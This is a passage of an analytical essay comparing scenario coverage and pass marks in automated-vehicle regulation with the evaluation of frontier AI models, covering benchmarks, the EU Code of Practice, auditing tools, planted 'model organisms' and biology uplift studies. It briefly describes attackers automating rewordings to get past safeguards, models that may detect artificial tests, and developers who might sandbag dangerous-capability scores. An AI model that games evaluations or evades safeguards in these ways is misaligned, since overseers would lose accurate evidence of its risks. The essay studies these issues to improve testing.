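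Adding the other car's acceleration generally improved the cut-in results, but no simplification was best for every driver model and every definition of failure. Engineers also can't keep adding parameters, because each one makes the space harder to fill and the frequency of each combination harder to estimate. Regulation 157 does not currently require a justification for the chosen parameters, and de Gelder and Op den Camp recommend that it should. They tested driver models rather than commercial systems, so the size of the distortion for a real product is uncertain. But they seem right about their central point, which is that a manufacturer can run every scenario in a grid and still get a misleading answer if the grid varies the wrong parameters.

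### What coverage measures

Coverage is the share of a stated set that the tests reach. Suppose engineers divide an ODD into 1,000 cells, each a combination such as "cut-in, wet road, night", and test 900 of them, so that simple coverage is 90%. If the 100 untested cells account for 30% of actual driving, coverage weighted by exposure (how common each situation is) is 70%. A manufacturer could truthfully report either figure, so a coverage claim means little unless the manufacturer also states the set and the weights.

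Carmakers have not settled how to judge coverage either. The European Commission's vehicle regulation mentions minimum coverage thresholds as one way to assess test results, but the passage gives no figure. Shinde and colleagues know of no published metric for how well a set of scenarios covers the behaviours a vehicle needs. They also cite earlier research showing a persistent gap between the number of scenarios needed statistically and the number that computers can run.

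Neither kind of coverage accounts for situations nobody has thought of, because they are missing from the set. A catalogue can reach 100% coverage without including a light aircraft making an emergency landing on the motorway. Combining lists does not help much if none of them includes aircraft.

Statisticians can estimate roughly how much a scenario catalogue is missing, using a method that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose a fleet records 50,000 unusual events, sorts them into kinds, and finds 100 kinds that occurred exactly once. The chance that the next unusual event will be of a new kind is then about 100 in 50,000, or 0.2%. The estimate does not measure how dangerous the new event will be. It also assumes that future traffic will resemble past traffic, which is usually reasonable for roads, at least over a few years.

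### What serves as a catalogue for frontier models

No regulator has published a scenario catalogue for frontier AI with parameter ranges like those for a cut-in. Developers use several partial substitutes.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed scoring method. It includes only what its writers thought of and could grade, which favours questions with clear answers. People usually argue that a benchmark is broad because it has many questions on many subjects. This is like counting the scenarios in a vehicle test catalogue, and it doesn't show whether the questions resemble what users will ask.

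The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires evaluations to have external validity, meaning that the results can be used as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. A provider may show this by documenting how diverse the test environment is and how it differs from the real world.

The Code also uses benchmarks to compare models. A provider can avoid some duties, such as commissioning independent external evaluations, if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed. The new model must score no higher on tests of general and risk-specific capabilities, apart from negligible or immaterial differences. The provider must also foresee no materially different risk scenario and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. This is a kind of interpolation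 between models, and it is reasonable where risk depends mainly on capability. It would be much less reliable for a model's tendency to deceive people, since two models with equal scores could differ greatly in that tendency. The last condition partly addresses this, but only for differences the provider knows about.

**The EU Code's risk scenarios.** The Code defines a systemic risk scenario as one in which a systemic risk from a model might materialise. To identify these risks, the provider lists candidates under five headings (public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole) and considers the nature and sources of each candidate. The provider must always include four specified risks, among them chemical and biological attacks and harmful manipulation. It must then develop scenarios for each identified risk, but the Code says only that their number and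 level of detail should be "appropriate".

The provider uses the scenarios to work out the steps that could lead to harm. When it tests the model, it must try at least as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as the misusers in the scenario could. A scenario about a lone amateur therefore permits a weaker test than one about a skilled group. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test for foreseeable harms.

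In driving terms, these scenarios are still only descriptions in words. The Code could support a more systematic set, because it lists 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies and 13 other factors, such as access to tools, as possible sources of risk. Combining one from each list gives 1,820 triples, far fewer than the 160,000 cut-ins. But an engineer needs only four numbers to simulate a cut-in. For a triple such as "long-term planning, collusion with other models, weak human oversight", somebody still has to invent a story, build an environment and decide what counts as failure. The lists are also explicitly non-exhaustive.

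METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, has published a sample safety framework based on the Code. Like the Code, it includes open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour without following a fixed list. This is the most direct way to find situations missing from a catalogue. When testers find nothing, though, it is hard to tell whether they were thorough or looked in the wrong places.

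A threat model describes who might cause harm, what they want and which steps they would have to take. It covers only some pathways to harm, usually those that experts consider important. For cyber offence, the Code mentions finding vulnerabilities automatically, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of vulnerabilities), using the exploits in an operation and scaling up the attack. For weapons, the steps it mentions include design, acquisition, release and use.

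An older template from METR connects these threats to tests. For each risk, it gives sample wording for an unacceptable level of capability, scenarios, evaluations and mitigations. Its cyber example begins with a model that can carry out cyberattacks autonomously. Developers may change the wording, so two companies could use the same template and test for quite different attackers.

The argument for breadth is better here than for benchmarks, because if every attack of a certain kind has to pass through a few difficult steps, testers can cover all of those attacks by covering the steps.

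Developers also use models to write tests. In Anthropic's open-source tool Petri, released in October 2025, a researcher describes a situation to explore in ordinary language. An "auditor" model then plays the user, simulates any tools and holds a long conversation with the model under test, and another model scores the transcript. Anthropic argues that models have far too many possible behaviours for people to check by hand, so Petri samples widely across them. Its later tool Bloom tests a single behaviour in more depth. It starts from a description of the behaviour, such as flattering users' delusions, and generates many situations to measure how often it appears.

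Both tools draw their situations from what the generating model can produce, guided by what the researcher wrote. A thousand generated situations may be variations on the same few plots, and the model under test may detect that they are artificial. Testers can get some evidence of a tool's thoroughness by planting a fault. The Code's list of evaluation methods includes "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a known bad behaviour. If a tool misses the planted behaviour, its failure to find problems in other models is little evidence that they have none. Finding the planted behaviour is weaker evidence about the tool, because researchers can plant only faults they have already thought of.

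Driving engineers also generate tests automatically, but they can correct for the generator's bias. In importance sampling, software selects dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in real use and then reweights the results. If *p* is again the frequency in real use and *q* is the frequency in the tests, each failure has a weight of *p*/*q*. Suppose very close cut-ins make up 1% of real cut-ins but half of the tests. Each failure among them then has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or one-fiftieth. Bloom also reports a rate of bad behaviour, but a tester would need to know *p* to convert it into a rate among real users.

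### Why coverage weakens for language

The number of possible inputs cannot fully explain why language models are harder to cover with a scenario catalogue than automated vehicles are. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different sequences of just 20 tokens. But the number of possible cut-ins is infinite. A gap of 30 metres and a gap of 30.1 metres are different scenarios, and nobody worries about testing both.

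Testers can ignore the difference because driving parameters have a natural distance and small changes in them usually have small effects. The European Commission's cut-in requirement, for example, is based on the time to collision, the seconds left before impact if neither vehicle changes speed. Where no passengers are standing or unbelted, a vehicle that is 20 km/h faster than the car cutting in must avoid a crash if at least 0.71 seconds remain. At 40 km/h faster, the figure is 1.18 seconds. Someone who knew only these two figures could take their midpoint, about 0.94 seconds, and get the regulation's figure for 30 km/h. Because braking follows simple physics, a grid of tests also supports claims about the values between those tested.

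Language has no agreed distance of this kind. Two notes for the hospital triage tool, "the chest pain started an hour ago" and "the chest pain stopped an hour ago", differ by one word but may call for different levels of urgency. The same complaint in English and Polish may share no words but should get the same rating. Engineers can convert texts into lists of numbers and measure how far apart the lists are, but the common methods mostly capture whether two texts are about similar things, so they would probably place the two chest-pain notes close together.

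A developer could test whether a proposed measure of distance between prompts is useful, much as de Gelder and Op den Camp tested parameters. The developer would start with prompts that the model handled well, change each one by a small distance, and count how often the new response was bad. If this rarely happened, the developer would have some grounds to interpolate between tested prompts, at least for users who are not trying to cause a failure.

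Cars partly share this problem. Interpolation works for speeds and gaps, but a car also has to recognise what its cameras see, and testing a grid of cut-ins with one model of van does not show that the car will recognise every van. Wiesbrock mentions an image classifier that mistook a panda for a gibbon, and says that this and related research suggests testers can always find such counterexamples.

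Driving also has better exposure data. In the German recordings, de Gelder and Op den Camp found 2,992 cut-ins across 109,986 vehicle tracks, or about one for every 37 tracks. Testers can use such figures to decide which gaps in a catalogue matter. AI developers have some exposure data too. A company that runs a model on its own servers can study what people ask, subject to privacy limits, and the EU Code requires providers to describe how people have used the model and are likely to use it. For ordinary use of a hosted model, these data may be enough to build a fairly representative test set. They help less with a new capability, which people will use in ways that no log contains, and hardly at all with weights that people download and run themselves.

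Deliberate attack seems the most serious difference. A small gap in coverage is tolerable when failures are accidental, because few inputs fall into it, but an attacker searches for it. Suppose one in 10,000 rewordings of a forbidden request gets past a model's safeguards. A user who asks once has a 0.01% chance of success. A program that tries 10,000 independent rewordings has a 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63%, chance of at least one success. The attacker can then post the successful wording online, making a once-rare input common.

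This also makes the estimate of unseen kinds of event less reliable, because past logs are a good guide to future inputs only if nobody chooses inputs because they are absent from the logs.

### Covering harms instead of inputs

A defender of AI testing could accept all this and reply that testers should count serious harms and the pathways to them, rather than inputs. The public cares whether a model helps to cause an epidemic, however the request was phrased. There are far fewer serious harms than possible sentences, and perhaps few enough pathways to each harm for experts to list them.

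Testing the methods for each step of an attack takes far fewer tests than testing every route through it. Suppose the Code's four elements of a cyberattack are successive steps, with five methods for each. There are then 5^4 = 625 routes through the attack, but only 20 methods to test. If the model cannot help with any of the five methods for writing exploits, none of the 625 routes works for an attacker who depends on the model for that step. The wording of the request doesn't matter, because the claim is about what the model can do.

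This approach also recovers some of the ordering that language lacks. A car that avoids a collision at a gap of 10 metres will normally avoid one at 20 metres, other things being equal. If a model fails the easiest version of a task after expert testers have tried hard to help it, it will probably fail harder versions too. Attackers also have a rough order. In its rules on protecting models from theft, the Code describes one type of attacker as comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A defence that stops this group should normally stop a similar group with half the people and money.

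So coverage over pathways is a real improvement, and for some claims it may be sufficient. It has three important limits.

A list of harms from AI may be incomplete. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, compiled a long catalogue of risk sources for general-purpose AI, intended partly as a checklist. They say the central difficulty is making sure that no source or type of harm is overlooked, and they warn that neither their catalogue nor anything derived from it is exhaustive. Risks may also combine. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) describes its categories as interconnected and says they may amplify one another, so testing each category separately could miss harm that two risks cause together. Carmakers' catalogues also miss some situations, but roads change slowly, whereas each new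 model may be capable of something that its predecessors were not.

The list of pathways may also be incomplete. In the cyber example, a sixth method of writing exploits that the experts had missed would open 5^3 = 125 new routes. A capable model might even suggest that method. The conclusion also depends on the attacker. Somebody who can already write exploits does not need the model for that step, but may benefit greatly from its help with the other three. Testers therefore have to repeat the analysis for each type of attacker, not only for amateurs.

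The most important limit is that the argument works only while the model cannot help with some necessary step. Once it can help with all of them, the developer must rely on safeguards, which depend on how people phrase their requests. The developer must then make a claim about inputs again, while people choose inputs to defeat it. The same applies to harmful manipulation, because the conversation itself causes the harm and no difficult laboratory step is required. Coverage over harms is therefore most convincing for less capable models, where it is least needed, and becomes less useful as models improve.

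## The human reference driver as a pass mark

Suppose a test car crashes in one of 160,000 simulated cut-ins. An assessor can't fail it for that alone, because some crashes are unavoidable, such as when another vehicle swerves in one metre ahead. The third premise of the approval argument is that the pass mark expresses acceptable safety, so somebody has to decide which crashes count as failures. Under the United Nations text of Regulation 157, an active system must not cause any collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

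The scenario catalogue mostly determines whether a collision is foreseeable. To decide whether it is preventable, engineers rerun the scenario with a simulated "competent and careful" human driver in place of the automated system. The system must avoid any crash that the simulated driver avoids. Other crashes count as unpreventable, although the drafters expected automated systems to avoid some of them too.

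The regulation also sets a general safety standard by defining unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. A car could meet this standard and still crash in a few situations that a careful driver would handle. It could also fail the standard despite avoiding every preventable crash in the catalogue.

An annex provides two simulated drivers, performance models 1 and 2, for the three critical situations. The difference between them is clearest in the cut-in.

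### Model 1: wait, then brake hard

Model 1 never steers. In a cut-in, it works as follows:

1. The other car may wander up to 0.375 metres to either side of the centre of its lane, and the simulated driver ignores it.
2. When the other car's centre leaves that zone, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before the car can start to slow.
4. The driver then brakes only if the time to collision is under 2 seconds. Otherwise, the driver keeps going and waits.
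5. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to about 7.6 metres per second squared (m/s²), which is hard braking on a dry road, and stays there.

Suppose the automated car is 30 km/h faster than the car cutting in, so that the gap closes at 8.33 metres per second. The gap shrinks in three stages after the other car leaves its wandering zone:

- Before braking starts, 1.15 seconds pass and the gap shrinks by 8.33 × 1.15 = 9.6 metres.
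- While the braking builds up, the gap would shrink by 8.33 × 0.6 = 5.0 metres at constant speed. The growing deceleration saves 12.65 × 0.6³ / 6 = 0.5 metres, where 12.65 is the rate at which deceleration grows, in metres per second cubed. That leaves 4.5 metres. The closing speed has now fallen to 6.06 metres per second.
- Under full braking, the gap shrinks by another 6.06² / (2 × 7.59) = 2.4 metres before the two speeds match.

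The total is about 16.5 metres. If the gap was larger than that when the other car left its zone, the simulated driver avoids the crash and the automated car must avoid it too. The 2-second condition makes no difference at this boundary, because less than a second remains by the time the driver is ready to brake. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the same sum gives about 42 metres. (The annex allows slightly harder braking once the other car is fully in front, which these sums ignore.)

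At 30 km/h, the car covers more than half of the 16.5 metres before it starts to slow. The pass mark therefore depends heavily on the two reaction times, and an error of a few tenths of a second in either would change it by metres.

### Model 2: brake gently in advance

Model 1 either does nothing or brakes hard. In *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022) objected that careful drivers also slow down gently in advance, so that many emergencies never develop. They proposed the Fuzzy Safety Model, which became model 2. It uses fuzzy logic, which can rate a gap as somewhat unsafe instead of just safe or unsafe.

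The simulated driver first compares how long the other car would take to reach the driver's path at its present sideways speed with how long the driver would take to get completely past that car. If the other car would arrive before the driver is past, give or take a tenth of a second, their paths may cross.

The driver then gives the gap two scores between 0 and 1. The proactive score rises when the gap would be too short for comfort if the other car braked hard. The critical score rises above 0 only when comfortable braking might no longer prevent a crash at the current speeds. While the critical score is 0, the driver brakes at 4 m/s² multiplied by the proactive score. Once the critical score is above 0, the driver brakes at 4 to 6 m/s². Braking begins after a 0.75-second delay.

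With the automated car at 100 km/h and the other car at 70 km/h, the closing speed is again 30 km/h. The regulation's formulas then give a proactive score above 0 for any gap under about 94 metres. At 77 metres the score is about one-half, so the driver brakes gently at 2 m/s². The critical score stays at 0 until the gap falls to about 15 metres, assuming the driver has not yet slowed.

So model 2 can start braking when the other car is more than five times as far away as model 1's 16.5 metres. It can also brake in response to a slow sideways drift. At a gap of 77 metres, the driver would take about ten seconds to get past the other car. If both cars are 1.8 metres wide and start in the centres of 3.5-metre lanes, they are 1.7 metres apart sideways. A drift of 16 centimetres per second is then enough to make the driver brake.

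Mattas and colleagues compared four models against real traffic and found that theirs best separated preventable from unpreventable scenarios. They also found that anticipation greatly reduced the number of unpreventable scenarios. But they were testing their own model, and their data came from ordinary motorway driving, which contains few emergencies.

### How the models compare with real drivers

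In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both models on real near-crashes from an American study that had put cameras and radar in more than 3,000 volunteers' cars.

A database search for an earlier student project had found 685 dangerous cut-ins, of which only three were crashes. The students had time to review 209 near-crashes and kept 51. They dropped cases in which the driver steered instead of braking, was distracted, or was in slow traffic or on a curved road, along with cases that did not look dangerous or had poor data. Olleja and colleagues cut the 51 to 38, mostly dropping cases in which they could not see the other car well enough to reconstruct its path.

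For each case, they removed the human driver's reaction from the reconstruction, kept the car at a constant speed, and let one of the models take over. They also ran each case with no reaction, which produced 24 crashes. The other 14 cases ended without a crash even when the driver did nothing, so they can't be used to test whether a model can prevent one.

Model 1 crashed three times. It braked in 34 of the 38 cases, and in 27 of those it braked later than the human. The median delay was 0.5 seconds. Model 2 never crashed. It braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 cases, with a median lead of 0.7 seconds. In five cases it braked more than 2 seconds earlier, and in one it braked for a car two lanes away.

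The crash comparison is slightly unfair to model 1. The researchers chose cases in which the human had avoided a crash, so a model could only do equally well or worse. But only three of the 685 events were crashes, so leaving them out can't have changed much. The small sample is a greater weakness, because three crashes in 24 cases are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 32%.

The finding about late braking is more reliable because it rests on nearly all the cases. The human drivers also don't seem to have been unusually good. Two-thirds of them were under 35, compared with about a third of licensed drivers in the United States. The original study mostly detected near-crashes from harsh braking or swerving, so it would have missed many drivers who saw the cut-in coming and eased off. Excluding distracted drivers makes the humans look better, but the database listed distraction as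 a factor in only 6.3% of the 685 events. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the drivers in their sample were probably closer to average or below-average drivers than to careful ones. If so, model 1 brakes later than the ordinary drivers it should outperform.

They trace the problem to the fixed reaction time. In all three of model 1's crashes, the other car was moving sideways fairly fast. With the car and lane widths used above, a car leaving its wandering zone is 0.475 metres from the lane line. It reaches the line in 0.95 seconds at a sideways speed of 0.5 metres per second, and in 0.32 seconds at 1.5 metres per second. Model 1 waits 1.15 seconds in both cases, but studies of rear-end emergencies have found that people react faster when the situation is more urgent.

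Model 2's early braking is harder to judge. A careful driver who sees a car edging over may well slow down, and Mattas and colleagues wanted to capture that behaviour. But suppose the other car wobbles harmlessly, then cuts in two seconds later. The simulated driver avoids the crash because it has already slowed for the wobble, while a careful human might reasonably have ignored the wobble and been unable to stop in time. The crash would then count as preventable under Model 2, and the automated car would have to do better than a careful human.

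### What an inaccurate model does to the rule

At a closing speed of 30 km/h, the gap shrinks by 4.2 metres in half a second. A driver who reacted half a second sooner than model 1 but was otherwise identical would need a gap of 12.4 metres instead of 16.5. A car judged only against model 1 could crash at any gap in between, and the manufacturer could truthfully say that the regulation's careful driver would have crashed too.

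The annex has no rule for which model prevails when they disagree, so a manufacturer could reasonably prefer the lenient one. Using model 2 instead also has a drawback, because a car that brakes for every small drift would annoy its occupants and surprise the drivers behind it.

However, Regulation 157 as a whole is stricter than model 1. The annex is only guidance, and the main text requires anticipatory behaviour towards cars that may cut in. It also contains a formula for cut-ins. The system must avoid the crash if the time to collision, when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane line, is more than

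*v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where *v* is the closing speed in metres per second. The other car must keep a constant speed, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. In effect, the formula describes a driver who starts braking at 6 m/s² after 0.35 seconds, which is far quicker than model 1.

The formula and the model can give opposite results for a fast cut-in. Suppose the closing speed is 30 km/h, the other car moves sideways at 1.5 metres per second, and 10 metres remain when its wheel reaches the formula's line. The time to collision is 1.2 seconds, above the formula's threshold of 1.04 seconds, so the system must avoid the crash. But the gap was only about 14.3 metres when the other car left its wandering zone, so model 1 would crash, and the crash would count as unpreventable under the model's guidance.

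Olleja and colleagues warn that a car that satisfies model 1 might crash in situations that people survive. They are right about the model, but the formula should catch some of those cars. The driving regulators' pass mark is exact to the hundredth of a second, but it took an outside team with 38 recordings to show that part of it was probably wrong. The team could run this check because software versions of both models are public.

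### A driver who never looks away

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, uses a more demanding reference driver called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"). NIEON is sober and always looking at the danger. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that no such driver exists, because everyone looks away from the road at times.

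NIEON's reaction time varies because the model represents a driver who expects traffic to continue in a certain way and reacts when events break that expectation. Olleja and colleagues suggest considering this approach for future reference drivers. NIEON can also steer. Waymo's engineers simulate it swerving left, swerving right and only braking, and keep the best of the three results. A human would have to choose a direction without knowing the outcome.

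In an earlier study that Kusano and colleagues cite, Waymo researchers put NIEON into reconstructions of real fatal crashes, replacing the driver who had to respond to someone else's surprising move. It reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. The result suggests how much safety people lose through inattention, impairment and poor choices in an emergency. It also implies that about a sixth of the risk would remain even with a driver who never looked away, at least if that driver started reacting only once the conflict began.

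Engineers group scenarios by the type of conflict and the other road user involved, and the Waymo system must do about as well as NIEON or better in each group, though not in every scenario. Kusano and colleagues defend this as a compromise. A single total could hide poor performance around cyclists, for example, while requiring the system to beat NIEON in every scenario would be impractical, especially since NIEON always swerves the right way.

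This seems reasonable, but the result then depends heavily on who draws the groups. If fast and slow cut-ins were in one group, a car could fail many fast ones and still pass. Waymo designed the reference driver, the groups and the tests itself. The tests cover only conflicts that another road user starts and leave out sensor failures, which Waymo assesses separately. Waymo does not weight the scenarios by how often they occur, so the results do not give a crash rate.

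### The average driver

Once a fleet has driven far enough, its operator can count crashes instead of simulating them. Waymo publishes a comparison of its crash rate with that of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The company estimates that average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had 3.77 per million miles. That is 82% fewer injury crashes for Waymo, or 841 fewer in total. By the same comparison, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death.

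The human crash rate comes from police records. The US road safety regulator estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, so Waymo raises the human rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo chose these adjustments and has an interest in the result, but the gap is too large for the reporting correction to explain. Waymo's own crash counts come from reports it must file with the regulator, so outsiders can check them.

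An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a reduction in crashes, though a smaller one. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same four cities, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

The standard set by the average driver varies from place to place, though. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so an automated car with a rate of 3 would pass easily in San Francisco but fail badly in Phoenix. The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections where the human rate implied 404, but 88 front-to-rear crashes where it implied 169. The company counts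 crashes regardless of fault, and a car has limited ability to avoid being hit from behind. The human benchmark also covers only surface streets, so it is of little use for judging freeway driving.

### Passing one comparison and failing another

The average driver is a statistical summary of everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. The careful driver is a person who could exist, with ordinary human reactions, who drives as lawmakers would like everyone to drive. The ideal driver has no lapses. The table gives invented figures for injury crashes per million miles to show how much these standards can differ.

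| | Starting a conflict | Responding to someone else's sudden move | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Careful driver | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Ideal driver | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Automated car | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

This automated car has half as many crashes as the average driver, so its maker could advertise a 50% reduction. But it has more crashes than a careful driver would, so it fails the overall standard in Regulation 157. It also responds to other vehicles' sudden moves worse than the average driver does. It has fewer crashes only because it rarely creates dangerous situations itself, and a test programme made up of cut-ins would reveal its poor responses.

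Conversely, a car could pass when judged crash by crash but fail on its total number of crashes. If it copied model 2, it might avoid every preventable cut-in crash in the catalogue, yet brake so often for harmless drifts that other cars kept running into it.

Two comparisons of Waymo's cars with human drivers in Austin gave conflicting results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo had a higher rate of police-reportable crashes than humans. Waymo's own figures, which run to June 2026, show 84% fewer injury crashes. The comparisons cover different years and different kinds of crash, so both can be correct. A regulator who had promised to approve any car "safer than a human" would have to decide which comparison to use.

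Before release, a new system has not driven enough driverless miles to establish a crash rate, so a regulator can hardly avoid using some kind of simulated driver as the standard. A careful driver is the most defensible choice. If a system only had to match the average driver, it could be as dangerous as a road population that includes drunk drivers. Requiring it to match an ideal driver could keep a car off the road that would prevent most injuries. But the careful driver is also the hardest of the three to define. Researchers can measure the average from crash records and define the ideal by removing lapses, whereas deciding how much care is enough takes a judgement that traffic data can't supply.

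### What Regulation 185 keeps

The rules for driverless vehicles keep the careful driver as the minimum standard. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) calls this a central principle of the parallel global text. But the rules do not set the test procedures. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the manufacturer has to show in its safety case that its system meets the standard.

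The detail is going into a separate guidance document. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed wording asking manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply the idea of a careful driver, taking account of national differences. They could use a reference driver or a behaviour-based approach, which presumably means judging directly how the car drives, for instance by how much room it leaves. A fuller version of the wording, also summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, describes the careful driver as a "general concept" and lets manufacturers combine approaches, without presuming that any one is better.

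This freedom makes sense because Model 1 describes one driver in one lane on a motorway, and nobody has an equivalent for every encounter on a city street. A regulation that prescribed such a model would also make its mistakes binding. NIEON, or a better model, can now serve as evidence without an amendment to the treaty text.

The manufacturer now helps to choose its own pass mark. It could pick a comparison that favours its car, and a reference driver inside a confidential safety case would not get the outside scrutiny that Olleja and colleagues gave model 1. Authorities may also differ in what they accept, although countries that apply the regulation recognise one another's approvals. The drafters respond that manufacturers should select, process and interpret their data on human drivers appropriately, which leaves the assessor to decide what is appropriate. The forum may adopt the guidance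 in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Since the regulation will probably take effect about two months earlier, the first applicants may have to defend their choice of careful driver before the authorities have agreed on how to judge it.

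## What a pass mark for general-purpose AI could be compared with

An automated vehicle passes its tests by driving well enough, whereas a model raises concern in a dangerous-capability test by performing too well. If the model can guide an amateur through building a weapon, the developer needs strong safeguards before releasing it, but may need none if the model gets every step wrong.

Regulation 157 uses a careful driver to set the minimum performance for an automated vehicle. A pass mark for dangerous capabilities has to be a maximum instead, and it is much less obvious which human's performance, if any, should set it.

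### What changes when a high score is bad

A carmaker wants its car to perform as well as it can, so an assessor rarely has to ask whether the car could have braked sooner. An AI developer benefits from a low score on a weapons test, and could get one by trying a single clumsy prompt. The assessor therefore needs to know how hard the testers tried to get a high score, as well as what the model scored.

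The reversal also changes which errors in the human reference are dangerous. If the reference driver reacts too slowly, as performance model 1 seems to, unsafe cars pass. If the experts in a weapons test are too weak, the model looks more dangerous than it is, which may cost the developer money but errs on the side of caution. Choosing experts who are too good is dangerous, because the model can then improve much further before anyone calls it expert-level.

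Inconclusive evidence also has different consequences. A carmaker doesn't get approval unless it can show that its car avoids preventable crashes, whereas an AI developer that finds no danger may conclude that the model is safe, even if its tests were too small to find any.

Tests of behaviour, such as whether a model is honest or refuses harmful requests, are closer to driving because a high score is good. But Regulation 157 can refer to a careful driver only because millions of licensed people do the same task as the car. Nobody is licensed to do what a general-purpose model does, which includes answering strangers' questions about tax, grief and chemistry. The human standards that do exist also conflict, since a lawyer must not mislead a client but a kind friend might praise a bad poem.

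Refusing too often is also a failure, as it is for an automated vehicle to brake for every harmless drift. A pharmacist might discuss a lethal dose with a nurse but ask a stranger why they want to know. A regulator would have to limit both harmful answers and needless refusals, without the equivalent of crash statistics to help decide how many of one to accept to avoid the other.

### Qualified experts

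An expert baseline shows whether a model can do a particular task as well as people who do it for a living. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used such baselines for four sets of biology questions. Each question listed 4 to 10 statements, and a correct answer had to pick out all the true ones. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues.

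Experts got 22% right on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, and 31% on a test about human pathogens. These scores are better than they look, because guessing gets a question with four statements right only once in 16 tries, and one with ten statements about once in a thousand. Still, experts who get most questions wrong are an odd standard for dangerous competence. At work, they could ask a colleague, run an experiment and try again the next day. The baseline therefore probably understates what experts can do, which is the safer error in this kind of test.

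Readers can judge a comparison with human experts only if the researchers describe the test conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. It also asks for the human scores, the resources available to participants and any differences between the human test and the model's. Without these details, readers can't tell whether "better than experts" means better than specialists with a day in the library or better than students with ten minutes. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three frontier model reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable gaps.

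Even a well-measured baseline is of little use for predicting what happens when an amateur uses the model, because an amateur may not know to ask the questions an expert would, even if the model can answer them.

### What people achieve with a model's help

Uplift studies address this directly. Two from February 2026 used models of roughly the same generation and got very different results.

Zhang and colleagues gave novices computer-based biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between working with AI and working with only the internet. Another 47, with scientific backgrounds and programming experience, each worked under only one of these conditions. Accuracy rose from about 5% with only the internet to just over 17% with AI, or roughly three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times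 more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. With AI, the novices also beat the expert baseline on three of the four tests that had one.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to do laboratory work using either the internet alone or the internet plus frontier models without safety filters. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

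The participants with AI did somewhat better at the intermediate stages. In cell culture, 69% of them succeeded, against 55% of the others, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. But both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Handling cells takes skills that people may learn more easily by watching than by reading, and the models' answers about which genetic sequences and materials to use were often wrong.

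Treating the laboratory result as a pass would be a mistake. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. So few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula, an 80% chance would require about 310 people in each group, four times as many as the trial had. If "no significant difference" were enough to pass, developers would have a reason to run small trials.

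A better rule would make the developer show that uplift is below a stated limit. If the limit were a doubling of the success rate, the laboratory trial would fail this rule even though the group with AI did slightly worse, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which extends above 2.

An uplift figure also depends on what materials the comparison group has. In one of the computer-based tasks, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the scientific paper describing the underlying method. The group without AI scored 0.58 and the group with AI scored 0.53, so the uplift disappeared. A developer could get a similar result by giving the comparison group unusually good materials.

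Users' skill also matters. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 0.49, while novices using models scored only 0.25. Uplift could rise as people get better at using AI, even if the model doesn't change. The score a model gets alone may therefore better predict what its users will achieve in a year or two.

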